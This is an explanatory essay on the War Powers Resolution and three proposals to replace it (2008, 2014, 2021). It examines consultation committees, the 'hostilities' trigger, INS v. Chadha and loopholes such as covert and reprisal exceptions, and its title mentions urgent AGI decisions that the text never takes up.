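# Replacing the War Powers Resolution with a standing consultation committee: three proposals, and what they offer for urgent AGI decisions

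## What the War Powers Resolution requires and why people want to replace it

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, in the last years of the Vietnam War. The law requires the United States president to consult Congress before sending troops into fighting, to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, if Congress has not authorized the operation. Presidents of both parties have held that parts of it are unconstitutional, and many members of Congress who share its aims think it has failed. Three proposals, from 2008, 2014 and 2021, would replace it, and two of them center on a standing committee of congressional leaders. All three address how a large legislature can take part in a decision that the executive makes quickly and partly in secret. Urgent government decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning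 AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, raise the same problem.

### Who decides on war, and how Congress makes a law

The Constitution divides war powers between Congress, which declares war and raises and funds the armed forces, and the president, who commands them. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) recounts that James Madison persuaded the Constitutional Convention of 1787 to change "make" to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

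Almost everyone accepts that exception, but they disagree about how far it extends. Executive branch lawyers now maintain that a president may use force without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and stays short of "war", which they define as prolonged and substantial fighting that puts American troops at significant risk. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, finds it hard to name a national interest that would fail the first condition.

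To stop a president, Congress ordinarily has to pass a law. A bill needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override the veto. A joint resolution follows the same route and has the same force. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers but never goes to the president, so he cannot veto it and it does not normally have the force of law.

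The War Powers Resolution, a joint resolution, itself became law through a veto override. President Nixon vetoed it on October 24, 1973, and on November 7 the House overrode him by 284 to 135 and the Senate by 75 to 18, according to Wikipedia's *War Powers Resolution*. The House had four more votes than the two-thirds majority required.

### What the 1973 law requires, step by step

The United States Code's *War Powers Resolution* (2010) requires the president to consult with Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing forces into hostilities, or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, and to keep consulting until the forces are out.

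Within 48 hours of introducing forces, the president must also send a written report to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. It has to give the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the operation. Three situations call for such a report:

- forces enter hostilities or imminent hostilities;
- forces equipped for combat enter foreign territory, airspace or waters;
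- reinforcements substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

Only a report required by section 4(a)(1), the hostilities clause, triggers a 60-day deadline, which runs from the day the report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier. The president must end the operation by then unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an attack on the United States. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that the safety of the troops requires it, but only to complete a withdrawal already under way.

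A vote to fund the operation does not count as authorization unless the statute specifically authorizes the fighting and states that it does so for the purposes of the 1973 law. Congress spelled this out because, as Ruhl notes, a federal appeals court in 1971 had treated military appropriations as enough to ratify the war in Southeast Asia.

The War Powers Resolution recognizes a president's power to enter hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the country or its forces, and it states that it grants no new authority. Some people read the 60 days as permission for a president to fight for any reason, but the text does not support that reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) describes the 60 days as mainly a window in which Congress might authorize an operation that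 lacks approval.

Under section 5(c), Congress could also order the president to remove the forces at any time before the deadline, by concurrent resolution. Expedited procedures force such a resolution out of committee and onto the floor. In each chamber in turn, the committee has 15 days to report the resolution and the full chamber has three more days to vote, unless that chamber votes to do otherwise. On that timetable, an order to withdraw would take 36 days to pass Congress, or somewhat longer if the chambers passed different versions.

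### What INS v. Chadha did to the removal order

Section 5(c) was the strongest tool in the law because it let simple majorities in Congress end a war over the president's objection. Its legal basis came into doubt within ten years, when the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, on June 23, 1983. The Court struck down a statutory power that let a single chamber of Congress overturn the executive's decision to allow a deportable immigrant to stay. It held that Congress can change the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislature only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a lower court's ruling against a provision that required a vote of both chambers, which is closer to what section 5(c) provides. Under these rulings, Congress can bind the executive only by passing a law.

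Neither case concerned war, and no court has ruled on section 5(c). *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) reports the conventional view that section 5(c) is probably unconstitutional. Justice White's dissent in *Chadha* listed it among the provisions that the decision would invalidate. Some scholars argue that it survives because Congress was trying to take back a power it had delegated in *Chadha*, whereas the power over war belongs to Congress in the first place. That argument is respectable, but few lawyers would rely on it.

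Congress responded within months. It left section 5(c) in place and added a second route, a joint resolution ordering the removal of forces, with expedited procedures only in the Senate. A joint resolution is safe from *Chadha* because it goes to the president, but that also lets him veto it, and a president who has chosen to fight almost certainly will. Since 1983, stopping a war has therefore taken two-thirds of both chambers rather than the majority that was enough before, at least on paper. By Anderson's count, Congress had passed two joint resolutions under the new procedure by June 2026, and President Trump vetoed both.

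Congress tested the older route that same month by passing a concurrent resolution that ordered forces out of hostilities with Iran, the first such order to pass both chambers since 1973. A White House official said the resolution had no force of law (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*), and the president later resumed bombing. Anderson argues that such votes still carry some legal weight, because they undercut the executive's claim that Congress has acquiesced, and they may make judges more willing to hear a case.

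### Four complaints about the law

**"Congress" is too large to consult.** The Resolution requires the president to consult Congress, which has 535 voting members, but doesn't say which of them. The House's 1973 version named the leadership and the appropriate committees, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced that with looser wording to allow flexibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. The House committee's report on the bill also defined consultation as requiring that the decision still be pending, that the president take part in person, and that members receive all the relevant information, but none of these requirements reached the final text.

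Presidents and Congress soon disagreed about consultation. In 1975 President Ford directed that congressional leaders be told about four operations before they began, and his administration called this consultation. Most in Congress thought he had only notified them, because he had already decided. In 1980 President Carter did not consult Congress before the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and his administration argued that the mission depended on total surprise. A set list of members to consult would have weakened Carter's argument, because a dozen people are far more likely to keep a secret than 535. It would have helped little in Ford's case, where leaders were told in advance and the problem was the timing.

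**The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities."** The word triggers both the duty to consult and the clock. The House committee chose it over "armed conflict" because it seemed broader, and meant it to include confrontations where no one has fired yet but there is a clear and present danger of fighting. The executive branch has generally applied it only to actual exchanges of fire. A 1980 Justice Department opinion also narrowed the law by suggesting that strictly defensive action might not "introduce" forces into hostilities. Bridgeman adds that drone strikes, cyber operations and support for partner forces can all fall outside the executive branch's interpretation, even when they draw the country into an armed conflict.

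**The clock depends on a report under section 4(a)(1), which presidents avoid citing.** Grimmett (2010), in *The War Powers Resolution*, counted 127 reports from 1975 through 2009, only one of which cited that section. Ford filed it after Cambodian patrol boats seized the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship. The troops had already disengaged by then, so the clock had no operation left to stop. By March 2017 the Congressional Research Service had counted 168 reports, and still only one cited the section.

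*Methodology*, from New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security, gives more recent figures. It counts the first report on an operation separately from the updates that the law requires at least every six months, and lists more than 120 first reports as of July 2025 and more than 80 updates as of March 2025. Adding new first reports to the older total would mix two ways of counting.

One citation in 168 reports makes the evasion look larger than it is, because most reports describe deployments that did not involve fighting. Bridgeman found that 38 of the 105 initial reports filed through 2019 concerned hostilities or imminent hostilities. Much of that fighting was also brief. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, which draws on the same database, looks at nearly 40 reports of hostilities in which the stated aim was to answer a threat or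 to protect or rescue people. In 30 of them, the operation ended within two days. The complaint is really about a small number of long operations, the kind for which Congress wrote the deadline.

Legally, a president cannot stop the clock by leaving out a citation, because the 60 days also run from the date a report was due. But someone has to establish that a report was due. Congress has done so once, in 1983, when it determined that the clause had applied to the Marines in Lebanon since August 29 of that year. The same law authorized them to stay for 18 months. Judges have been unwilling to make that finding, and dismissed suits that members of Congress brought over El Salvador in 1981, the approaching Gulf War in 1990 and Yugoslavia in 1999, largely because Congress as a body had not acted.

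A frank report does not settle the matter either. In 2026 the Trump administration acknowledged in writing that hostilities with Iran had begun on February 28, which Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* calls unusual. The administration then argued that a ceasefire on April 7 had ended them after 38 days.

The War Powers Resolution is meant to end a war if Congress does nothing for 60 days, at which point the president must stop. Nixon objected in his veto message that this would check a president without any affirmative act by Congress. Later administrations added that a fixed deadline signals division at home, gives an enemy a reason to hold out, and raises the risk to troops in the field. The constitutional argument is weaker than it sounds, since some administrations have accepted that Congress may set a 60-day limit, as Bridgeman points out. The practical argument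 is harder to dismiss, and it should trouble supporters of Congress too, because members can let the deadline pass without recording a view on the war.

In practice, congressional inaction has tended to favor the president. He disputes that the clock is running, the courts decline to decide, and an operation that Congress has neither approved nor forbidden continues. As a result, people with opposite aims criticize the same clause. In June 1995 the House rejected an amendment to repeal the law's central features by only 217 votes to 201. Reformers who side with Congress want to keep a deadline and attach a penalty to it.

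## The three proposals and why none became law

The Commission's 2008 draft and the 2014 bill, which follows it closely, would give the president a fixed group of congressional leaders to consult, but would leave open which branch has the final say on war. The 2021 bill would give Congress the final say by requiring the president to get authorization before fighting and automatically cutting off money for unauthorized operations. None of the three became law, and neither did several earlier attempts.

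### Earlier plans for a consultative group

In the late 1980s President Reagan sent warships to protect Kuwaiti oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, and his administration would not concede that the ships had entered hostilities. Representatives Howard Berman, Dante Fascell and Lee Hamilton then wrote H.J. Res. 675 of 1988, as Berman recounted in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *The Role for Congress and the President in War* (2009). The resolution would have required the president to consult a permanent group of congressional leaders and other members whom each party's caucus picked. With a standing group in place, an administration could no longer say that consultation was unnecessary or impractical.

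The U.S. Senate's *New War Powers Act* (1988), or S.J. Res. 323, proposed a similar plan. Senators Robert Byrd, Sam Nunn, John Warner and George Mitchell introduced it on May 19, 1988, and it went to the Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would regularly consult six people: the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. If a majority of the six asked, he would have to consult a group of 18 that added senior members of the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees.

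The 18 members would have been able to determine that the president should have reported a deployment. They could also have introduced a joint resolution, subject to expedited procedures, to authorize the operation or end it.

Hamilton tried again on October 28, 1993, as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His H.R. 3405 would have created a Standing Consultative Group, with members appointed by the Speaker and the Senate majority leader after consulting the minority leaders. Some members liked the idea but thought Congress could create such a group without amending the War Powers Resolution. Peter DeFazio had introduced a rival bill the day before, the U.S. House of Representatives' *War Powers Amendments of 1993* (1993), which would have rewritten the 1973 law and had Bernie Sanders among its cosponsors. Hamilton later served on the Commission, and Sanders sponsored the 2021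 bill.

### The National War Powers Commission

In February 2007 the Miller Center, an institute at the University of Virginia that studies the presidency, set up the National War Powers Commission. Its chairs were James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, and Warren Christopher, who held the same post under President Clinton. The commission met seven times over 13 months and interviewed more than 40 witnesses (National War Powers Commission, 2008). Its 12 members, half Democrats and half Republicans, included former members of Congress, a former national security adviser, a retired admiral and a former federal appeals judge.

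The Commission published its unanimous report on July 8, 2008. Baker liked to point out that Abner Mikva and Edwin Meese had both signed it. Mikva had been a Democratic congressman before he became a judge, and Meese had been Reagan's attorney general.

They could agree because the Commission set aside the question that divided them, which was which branch may take the country to war. Christopher explained at a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing in April 2009 that the members had discussed this question at length and concluded that only a constitutional amendment or a decisive Supreme Court ruling could settle it (*War Powers in the 21st Century*, 2010). They looked for a practical procedure instead, and wrote it as a draft statute so that Congress would have something concrete to work on.

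Under the draft, the president would consult a joint committee of 20 congressional leaders before a significant armed conflict, or within three days of its start if secrecy or an emergency prevented earlier consultation. The committee would have its own staff and access to intelligence. If Congress had not authorized the operation within 30 days, both chambers would have to vote on a concurrent resolution of approval. If that resolution failed, any member could propose a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto.

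One clause leaves the constitutional dispute unresolved. By supporting or complying with the act, neither branch would "in any way limit or prejudice" its right to assert its own war powers or to challenge the other's. A president could therefore consult the joint committee while maintaining that he did not have to, and a member of Congress could vote for the act while believing that only Congress can start a war.

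This made agreement easier, but it left the act with little means of enforcement. Senator Bob Corker asked what would happen if Congress overrode a veto and the president kept fighting anyway. Baker replied that the constitutional conflict would remain and that politics would have to restrain the president. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, Representative Dan Burton suggested that public opinion was the only real means of enforcing the proposal, and Baker agreed.

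The chairmen of both committees liked the draft. Berman, who chaired the House hearing in March 2009, doubted that it balanced the branches sufficiently but was certain that it improved on existing law. John Kerry, the Senate chairman, valued the compulsory vote most, because Congress had so often avoided taking a position. He also thought it better to settle the procedure when there was no crisis. But without a crisis, few members had a pressing reason to legislate. Floor votes cut the House hearing short before several members could ask questions, and the draft did not become law.

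### The 2014 bill

Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, revived the draft on January 16, 2014, when he introduced S. 1939 with John McCain, a Republican, and Angus King, an independent. In the Congressional Record (2014), Kaine called war powers the one obsession he brought to the Senate. He worried that troops might risk their lives in an operation the country's political leaders had never agreed on. McCain described the bill as the Commission's work and the start of a debate, and said other senators should feel free to amend it.

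McCain and Kaine drew different lessons from the Syria crisis that had just passed. In 2013 President Obama asked Congress to approve strikes after a chemical weapons attack, and the strikes never took place. McCain thought Obama could have ordered a few days of bombing on his own authority, and that asking had ended in a humiliating rebuff. Kaine argued in *On war powers, the case for a consistent process* that the request was roughly what the framers intended. Both could sponsor the bill because it takes no position on whether Obama had to ask.

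The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee and stayed there. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, sponsored a House version, which did not pass either. Later that year, Wells Bennett reported no progress in Lawfare's *Fence-Sitting and War Powers Reforms*. He noted that the Constitution Project, a legal advocacy group, opposed the bill, apparently because it exempted too many kinds of operation. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2015.

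### The 2021 bill

Senators Chris Murphy (a Democrat), Mike Lee (a Republican) and Bernie Sanders (an independent) introduced S. 2391 on July 20, 2021. They took a position on the constitutional question. *Sanders, Murphy, Lee Introduce Sweeping, Bipartisan Legislation To Overhaul Congress’ Role*, published by Sanders's office, quotes all three arguing that presidents have taken over decisions that belong to Congress.

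The bill's main change is that the president would need a majority of both chambers to continue a war beyond 20 days, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds of both to stop one. Without authorization by then, the operation would have to end and its funding would stop. Any authorization would have to state the mission, name the countries or groups the president may attack, and expire after two years. The bill would also end existing authorizations.

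The same rule would apply to arms exports and national emergencies. Congress can now block an arms sale only by passing a resolution that survives a veto. The bill would instead require an affirmative vote for certain large sales, such as tanks worth $14 million or more. An emergency declaration would need congressional approval within 30 days and renewal after a year, and no emergency could last longer than five years.

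Consultation is only a small part of this design. According to the summary from Senator Chris Murphy's office, the president must consult congressional leaders in each of the three areas. But the war powers title creates no consulting body, so a president would have no standing group to call, and no staff would support the leaders he chose to consult.

James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Peter Meijer, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House companion bill. Unlike the Senate text, the House bill includes provisions on international law and has no special procedures for approving arms sales, according to McGovern's office (*National Security Reforms and Accountability Act*). Both bills lapsed in January 2023.

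| | Commission's draft (2008) | 2014 bill | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Bipartisan commission at the University of Virginia | Kaine, McCain and King; Wolf in the House | Murphy, Lee and Sanders; McGovern and Meijer in the House |
| **Who is consulted** | Joint committee of 20 leaders | Joint committee of 20 leaders | Congressional leaders, with no standing body |
| **Trigger** | Significant armed conflict | Significant armed conflict | Hostilities, defined broadly |
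| **Prior authorization** | Not required | Not required | Required |
| **If Congress does nothing** | The operation may continue | The operation may continue | The operation must end after 20 days |
| **Money** | Congress would have to vote to stop it | Congress would have to vote to stop it | Stops automatically |
| **Constitutional dispute** | Left open | Left open | Resolved in favor of Congress |
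| **Outcome** | Two hearings in 2009 | Lapsed in January 2015 | Lapsed in January 2023 |

### Did the bills fail because they favored one branch?

Before the Commission's draft failed to become law, Hamilton told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that if people saw it as tilting power toward either branch, "the bill is dead." Baker added that such a bill might pass but would not become law. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. A bill that takes power from the president has to survive his veto, and a bill that gives him power needs a majority of members of Congress to give up some of their own.

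The 2021 bill fits this explanation. The War Powers Resolution does not, since it openly favored Congress and still became law, though only at the end of an unpopular war. The 2014 bill is harder to explain this way, because its sponsors adopted a text that the Commission had written to favor neither branch, and it got no further than the others. Hamilton could reply that what matters is how people saw the bill, and that many did think it favored one side. But critics can say that almost any war powers bill favors one side, because every such bill has to settle what happens when the branches disagree.

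Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress who had testified to the Commission, was the most thorough of those critics. In *The Baker-Christopher War Powers Commission* (2009), he argued that the draft strengthened presidents although the Commission presented it as neutral.

The Commission called the Constitution ambiguous because scholars disagree about it. Fisher replied that people also disagree about the limits of free speech, but nobody concludes that the principle is too unclear to protect. He found no real ambiguity before 1950, when President Truman went to war in Korea without asking Congress. Thomas Jefferson, for example, had told Congress that without its approval he could not go "beyond the line of defense" against the Barbary states of North Africa. The Commission had heard "congressionalists" and "presidentialists" on separate panels, and Fisher complained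 that its report summarized the two positions without judging which was better supported.

The other objections concern the procedure. A president could start a war after talking to 20 members, fewer than 4 percent of Congress, and need not follow their advice. Fisher calculated that the waiting periods would allow close to two months of fighting before Congress finished voting on approval. A vote to approve would have no legal effect, and the president could veto a resolution of disapproval and continue with the support of one-third plus one of the members of a single chamber. Senator Russ Feingold made the same calculation at the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing.

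Baker answered that presidents can already do all this, so the draft would give them nothing new. Since *Chadha*, that has been largely right in practice. But the draft would repeal the 60-day limit, and Congress would lose the legal argument that a war without authorization becomes illegal once the time runs out. The neutrality clause would not preserve the limit, because it protects what each branch claims under the Constitution, and the limit comes from a statute. Fisher is right that the draft tilts toward the president, although judges have declined to enforce the limit Congress would give up.

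Feingold and Berman worried instead that a president would treat a meeting with the joint committee as a substitute for a vote. Baker did not expect this. He said that presidents ask for votes because they want political support, and that they had obtained approval for nearly every major operation in 50 years. His argument looks weaker now, since Obama fought in Libya and Trump in Iran without a vote to authorize either operation. Hamilton's prediction also lends Fisher some support. Hamilton expected Congress to back the president in almost every case he could imagine, and thought presidents would enter military action with broader support under the procedure than without it.

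### Kaine's reply to Fisher

Fisher, by then at the Constitution Project, also criticized the 2014 bill, and Kaine answered him in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper. Kaine agreed with Fisher that the framers gave Congress the decision to go to war and that this decision demands a full debate. He did not defend the Commission's view that the Constitution is unclear. He objected that Fisher wrote as though existing practice produced such a debate.

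By Kaine's count, presidents had started military action without prior approval more than 120 times, while Congress had declared war in five conflicts. He reviewed the four most recent cases. In 2001 Congress passed an authorization with no time or geographic limits. In 2002 it voted on Iraq just before an election, five months before the war began. It never approved the 2011 Libya operation, and in 2013 only the 18 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted on Syria. Kaine wrote that James Madison had foreseen that presidents would overreach, but not that legislators would want to escape responsibility for hard decisions. To prevent that escape, the bill would make every member vote.

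Fisher and Kaine disagree about what it means when Congress does nothing. Kaine sees silence as a way for members to avoid blame. Fisher sees it as a legitimate way to refuse, so if a president asks for a war and Congress ignores the request, the president may not proceed. Fisher thinks Congress should have done this in October 2002, and that pressure to vote on unreliable intelligence led it to a damaging decision.

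Kaine describes recent practice more accurately, because presidents have not taken Congress's silence as a refusal. But a compulsory vote answers only part of Fisher's criticism, because the president could still veto the result, although every member would be on record. The Iraq example also weakens Kaine's case somewhat. He thought electoral timing had driven that debate, and a fixed deadline could force a vote at an equally bad moment.

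### Does Congress lack the law or the will?

Representative Dana Rohrabacher told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that no new statute was needed. He said Congress already had the powers it required but had been "gutless". He cited the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. The House tied 213 to 213 on authorizing the war, rejected both a declaration of war and an order to withdraw, and then voted with the Senate to fund it.

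The best explanation for why the 2014 bill did not become law is probably Bennett's suggestion in Lawfare that existing law suits members who prefer to wait. They can stay silent while an operation is under way, then claim credit if it succeeds or criticize the president if it fails. The bill would have made that harder, but it needed those same members' votes to pass. If it had passed, they could probably still have avoided the vote it required, for instance by changing their chamber's rules, but doing so would have been more difficult politically.

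Courage would not have been enough in 2026, however. Senators forced repeated votes on the war with Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) reported in March. Both chambers passed a concurrent resolution in June, but the president disregarded it. Congress could still refuse to fund the war, as Rohrabacher would say, but Ron Paul, who wanted Congress to use that power, admitted at the 2009 House hearing that members who try to do so "get painted as un-American" for abandoning troops in the field.

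Congress has two separate problems. Often most members would rather not vote on a war, and the Commission's draft and the 2014 bill would require them to. At other times a majority opposes a war but lacks the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Only the 2021 bill would help then, by requiring the president to win majority support to continue. But a compulsory vote would not protect a narrow majority from a veto, and under the 2021 bill's automatic cutoff, reluctant members could still let an operation end without taking a position on it.

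The proposal also faced a more ordinary obstacle in the Senate, where Corker told the Committee on Foreign Relations that a joint committee with its own staff would leave the existing committees "even less relevant". Those committees would have to approve any bill that created the new body. Richard Lugar and Ted Kaufman also had questions about the staff. This objection was probably not enough to stop the proposal by itself, since Kerry called the staff the least of the issues, Baker accepted that members could bring their own aides, and Hamilton was willing to leave the matter to Congress.

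### Smaller bills since 2021

Several members of Congress have since tried to change parts of the War Powers Resolution instead of replacing it. In April 2026, Representatives Barrett and Golden introduced the *War Powers Priority Procedures Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would revise the law's expedited procedures. In July, John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would add a funding limit to the law. The bill went to the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page *HR 9964* (2026). It takes the idea of a financial penalty from the 2021 bill but leaves out the rest of that bill's design.

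Kaine and Lee, who had sponsored opposite kinds of replacement, worked together that month on an even narrower bill. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (2026) announced the bill, which would repeal an Eisenhower-era authorization that no president has ever invoked and that allowed force in the Middle East to counter the Soviet Union.

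## Deciding what triggers the duty

A war powers law needs a trigger, the events that oblige the president to go to Congress. The trigger in the War Powers Resolution is "hostilities", which the law doesn't define. The Commission's draft and the 2014 bill would replace it with "significant armed conflict", which depends mainly on how long the fighting lasts. The 2021 bill would keep "hostilities" and define it by the use of lethal force.

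### Significant armed conflict

Under the U.S. Senate's *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014* (2014), a significant armed conflict is "any combat operation involving members of the Armed Forces lasting more than a week", as well as any that is "expected by the President to last" that long. A conflict that Congress has expressly authorized also counts, whatever its length. The bill then excludes any commitment of troops for one of seven purposes:

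- repelling an attack, or preventing an imminent one, on the United States, its territories, embassies or consulates, or its forces abroad;
- limited acts of reprisal against terrorists or states that sponsor terrorism;
- humanitarian missions after natural disasters;
- investigating or preventing crime abroad;
- covert operations;
- training exercises;
- protecting or rescuing American citizens, soldiers or diplomats abroad.

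The sponsors took this list almost word for word from the Commission's draft, which Fisher quoted in 2009.

Hamilton told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the National War Powers Commission spent a long time on the definition before settling on duration. Christopher said it chose duration because almost any significant action would last seven days or longer. The Commission also expected presidents to like a trigger that excluded minor engagements. It strongly encouraged advance consultation in lesser conflicts but did not require it.

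A trigger based on time has the advantage that outsiders can check it. A senator can tell when the eighth day has come without needing the administration's lawyers to agree that the fighting amounts to hostilities. But duration is a poor measure of importance. At the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing, Kerry asked whether size or time defined the trigger, and Baker said it was mostly time. Kerry later said he wanted the definition to single out something like the invasion of a country, which he thought was easy to distinguish from the 200 or so smaller occasions on which presidents had used force. The 2014 bill has no such test, so a president who expected to overthrow a foreign government in five days would not have to consult the joint committee first.

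The bill also leaves "combat operation" undefined. When Corker asked the Commission's witnesses about the American drone strikes then under way in Pakistan, Baker replied that such strikes could go on until they became a continuing combat operation of more than seven days. If a president ordered one strike a week for a year, it would be unclear whether that was one year-long operation or 52 short ones. Christopher conceded that such questions would always be difficult.

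### Hostilities in the 2021 bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *National Security Powers Act of 2021* (2021), hostilities exist whenever United States forces use, or come under, "lethal or potentially lethal force" in any domain, including cyberspace, even if the force is remote or intermittent.

The wording counters arguments that executive branch lawyers have made for decades. According to Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 14*, presidents of both parties have maintained that the 60-day limit does not apply if American forces face little danger or the fighting is intermittent. The Obama administration made this argument about Libya in 2011. A single missile fired from a drone would meet the 2021 definition, even if the drone's pilot was in no danger and never fired again.

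The bill also broadens "United States forces" to include deployed military or paramilitary personnel who work for any federal agency as employees, as contractors or under its direction. That would cover CIA paramilitary officers and armed contractors, whereas the 2014 bill refers only to members of the Armed Forces. People who conduct cyber operations count even if they never leave the United States, but only when they use lethal or potentially lethal force. An intrusion that cuts off a hospital's electricity would probably meet that condition, but one that steals files would not.

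The word "deployed" may leave a small gap. A government lawyer could argue that a drone pilot at a base in Nevada has not been deployed and so is not part of "United States forces". The bill's definition of "introduce" supports the opposite reading, because it includes "remotely launched, piloted, or directed attacks".

Help to foreign forces can also trigger the duty. The bill treats assigning American personnel to advise, accompany, supply or train a foreign force that is fighting as introducing American forces if the help makes the United States a party to the conflict, or is more likely than not to do so. The duty begins before American forces are fighting, once there is a "serious risk of hostilities", which the bill defines as a better than even chance that they will become engaged.

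Self-defense also counts, contrary to the Justice Department's 1980 opinion. But the bill lets the president act without waiting for a vote to repel a sudden attack on the United States, its territories, its armed forces or its citizens overseas, or to meet a "concrete, specific, and immediate" threat of one. This exception applies only if an effective defense could not wait for Congress to receive a briefing and vote within 72 hours.

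The president then has 48 hours to tell Congress what he did, why he acted without approval and whether the fighting is over. Within seven days he must request authorization, unless he certifies that he has withdrawn the forces and does not intend to send them back. If he claims self-defense, he can fight for 20 days while Congress considers his request. Under the 2014 bill, the same claim would exclude the operation from the definition.

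### The seven-day override

The Commission did not mean its exceptions to last indefinitely. In a written answer to Feingold after the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing, Christopher quoted section 4(B) of the draft, which covers an excepted action that "becomes a significant armed conflict as defined in section 3(A)". The president must then consult the joint committee, and the voting procedures also apply. Because section 4(B) refers only to the one-week test in 3(A), and not to the exceptions in 3(B), these requirements depend on the operation's length, regardless of its purpose.

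An operation that the president expects to finish within a week, and that does so, falls outside the duty whatever its purpose. The exceptions therefore matter only for longer operations. Section 4(B) requires consultation on those once they have run for a week, whereas without it they would be permanently exempt.

A misprint caused confusion about the seven-day rule at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' 2009 hearing. The committee's copy of the draft put the definitions in section 9, but the override still referred to section 3. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the committee's senior Republican, read the exceptions aloud and concluded that the seven-day rule did not apply to them. Christopher directed her to the override, and she replied that they seemed to have different versions. He later explained the error, and Berman restated the rule as "Consultation trumps exceptions after 7 days." Christopher's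 correction is also slightly wrong in the transcript, where he says both cross-references are to the list of exceptions, though one must have meant the one-week test.

The witnesses also disagreed about covert operations. Baker told Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, that covert action was completely exempt because other laws govern it. Christopher had said that the seven-day rule overrides every exception. Christopher's reading fits the clause better, since section 4(B) does not distinguish between exceptions. By April, Baker was telling senators that a covert operation could also become a significant armed conflict.

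The 2014 bill repeats the Commission's definition and exceptions but has no equivalent of section 4(B). Its general duty to consult regularly on significant matters of foreign policy has no deadlines and does not lead to a vote. Apart from this duty, the bill deals with excepted operations only in section 6(d), which requires a classified report each April on the previous year's non-covert operations. An operation that began in January might not appear in a required report for more than 15 months.

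The omission may have been an accident, since the text contains slips that suggest someone adapted the older version in a hurry. The definition begins "except as provided under paragraph (2)", although the exceptions are in subsection (b), and the clause on membership calls the joint committee "The Commission".

A president could bomb a state sponsor of terrorism for three months, describe the campaign as a limited reprisal, and avoid both consulting the joint committee and facing the compulsory vote. Troops abroad could keep repelling attacks for as long as the attacks continued. The 60-day limit would no longer apply.

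A supporter could answer that three months of bombing is not "limited", or that the purpose has at some point changed and the exception no longer applies. That is a fair reading, but Congress would have to win the argument against the executive branch's lawyers. The Commission's clause would avoid that argument because anyone can count the days, and adding a sentence like it would have fixed the 2014 bill.

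### How a president could avoid the duty

A president can most easily avoid advance consultation under the 2014 bill by expecting a short war, because the definition depends on what the president expects. Baker admitted to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that "you can't always get inside a President's head". Even an honest estimate could be too optimistic. Berman worried about a strike on nuclear sites that might take days but start a much longer war.

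A low estimate only delays the duty to consult, because fighting that runs past a week becomes a significant armed conflict whatever the president expected. But the delay matters because, as Corker pointed out, Congress finds it hard to undo an engagement once troops are in danger. The 2014 bill is also unclear about when a president must consult if an operation outlasts his estimate. He can no longer consult before the deployment, and the three-day grace period covers only secrecy and emergencies. The next fixed requirement is to consult at least every two months, though the bill's 30-day deadline for introducing a resolution of approval would probably come first.

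A president could also call an attack a limited reprisal. The bill doesn't define "limited" or "reprisal", and Fisher objected that the executive branch alone would decide what they meant. At the time, the State Department listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as sponsors of terrorism, so the exception would have let a president strike any of the five without involving Congress. Fisher also noted that the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant "letters of marque and reprisal", which originally licensed private ships to attack an enemy's. He reads the clause as giving Congress control of small wars as well as large ones, which would mean the Commission exempted something the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress.

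Feingold made the related point that even limited force against another government is an act of war. Christopher replied that prior approval is usually ideal but sometimes impossible, and that section 4(B) would apply if a reprisal grew into something longer. The sponsors of the 2014 bill could not say that their bill would apply in that case.

Calling the operation covert would be an even better way for a president to avoid the 2014 bill's duty to consult. If the CIA used only its own personnel, no members of the Armed Forces would be involved, and if soldiers took part, the exception for covert operations would still apply. The bill also does not define "covert". Corker observed that the strikes in Pakistan were already public knowledge, and Baker suggested that the government may have authorized some of them as covert action. The 2021 bill closes most of this gap by exempting covert action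 only if its intended effects are "exclusively non-lethal".

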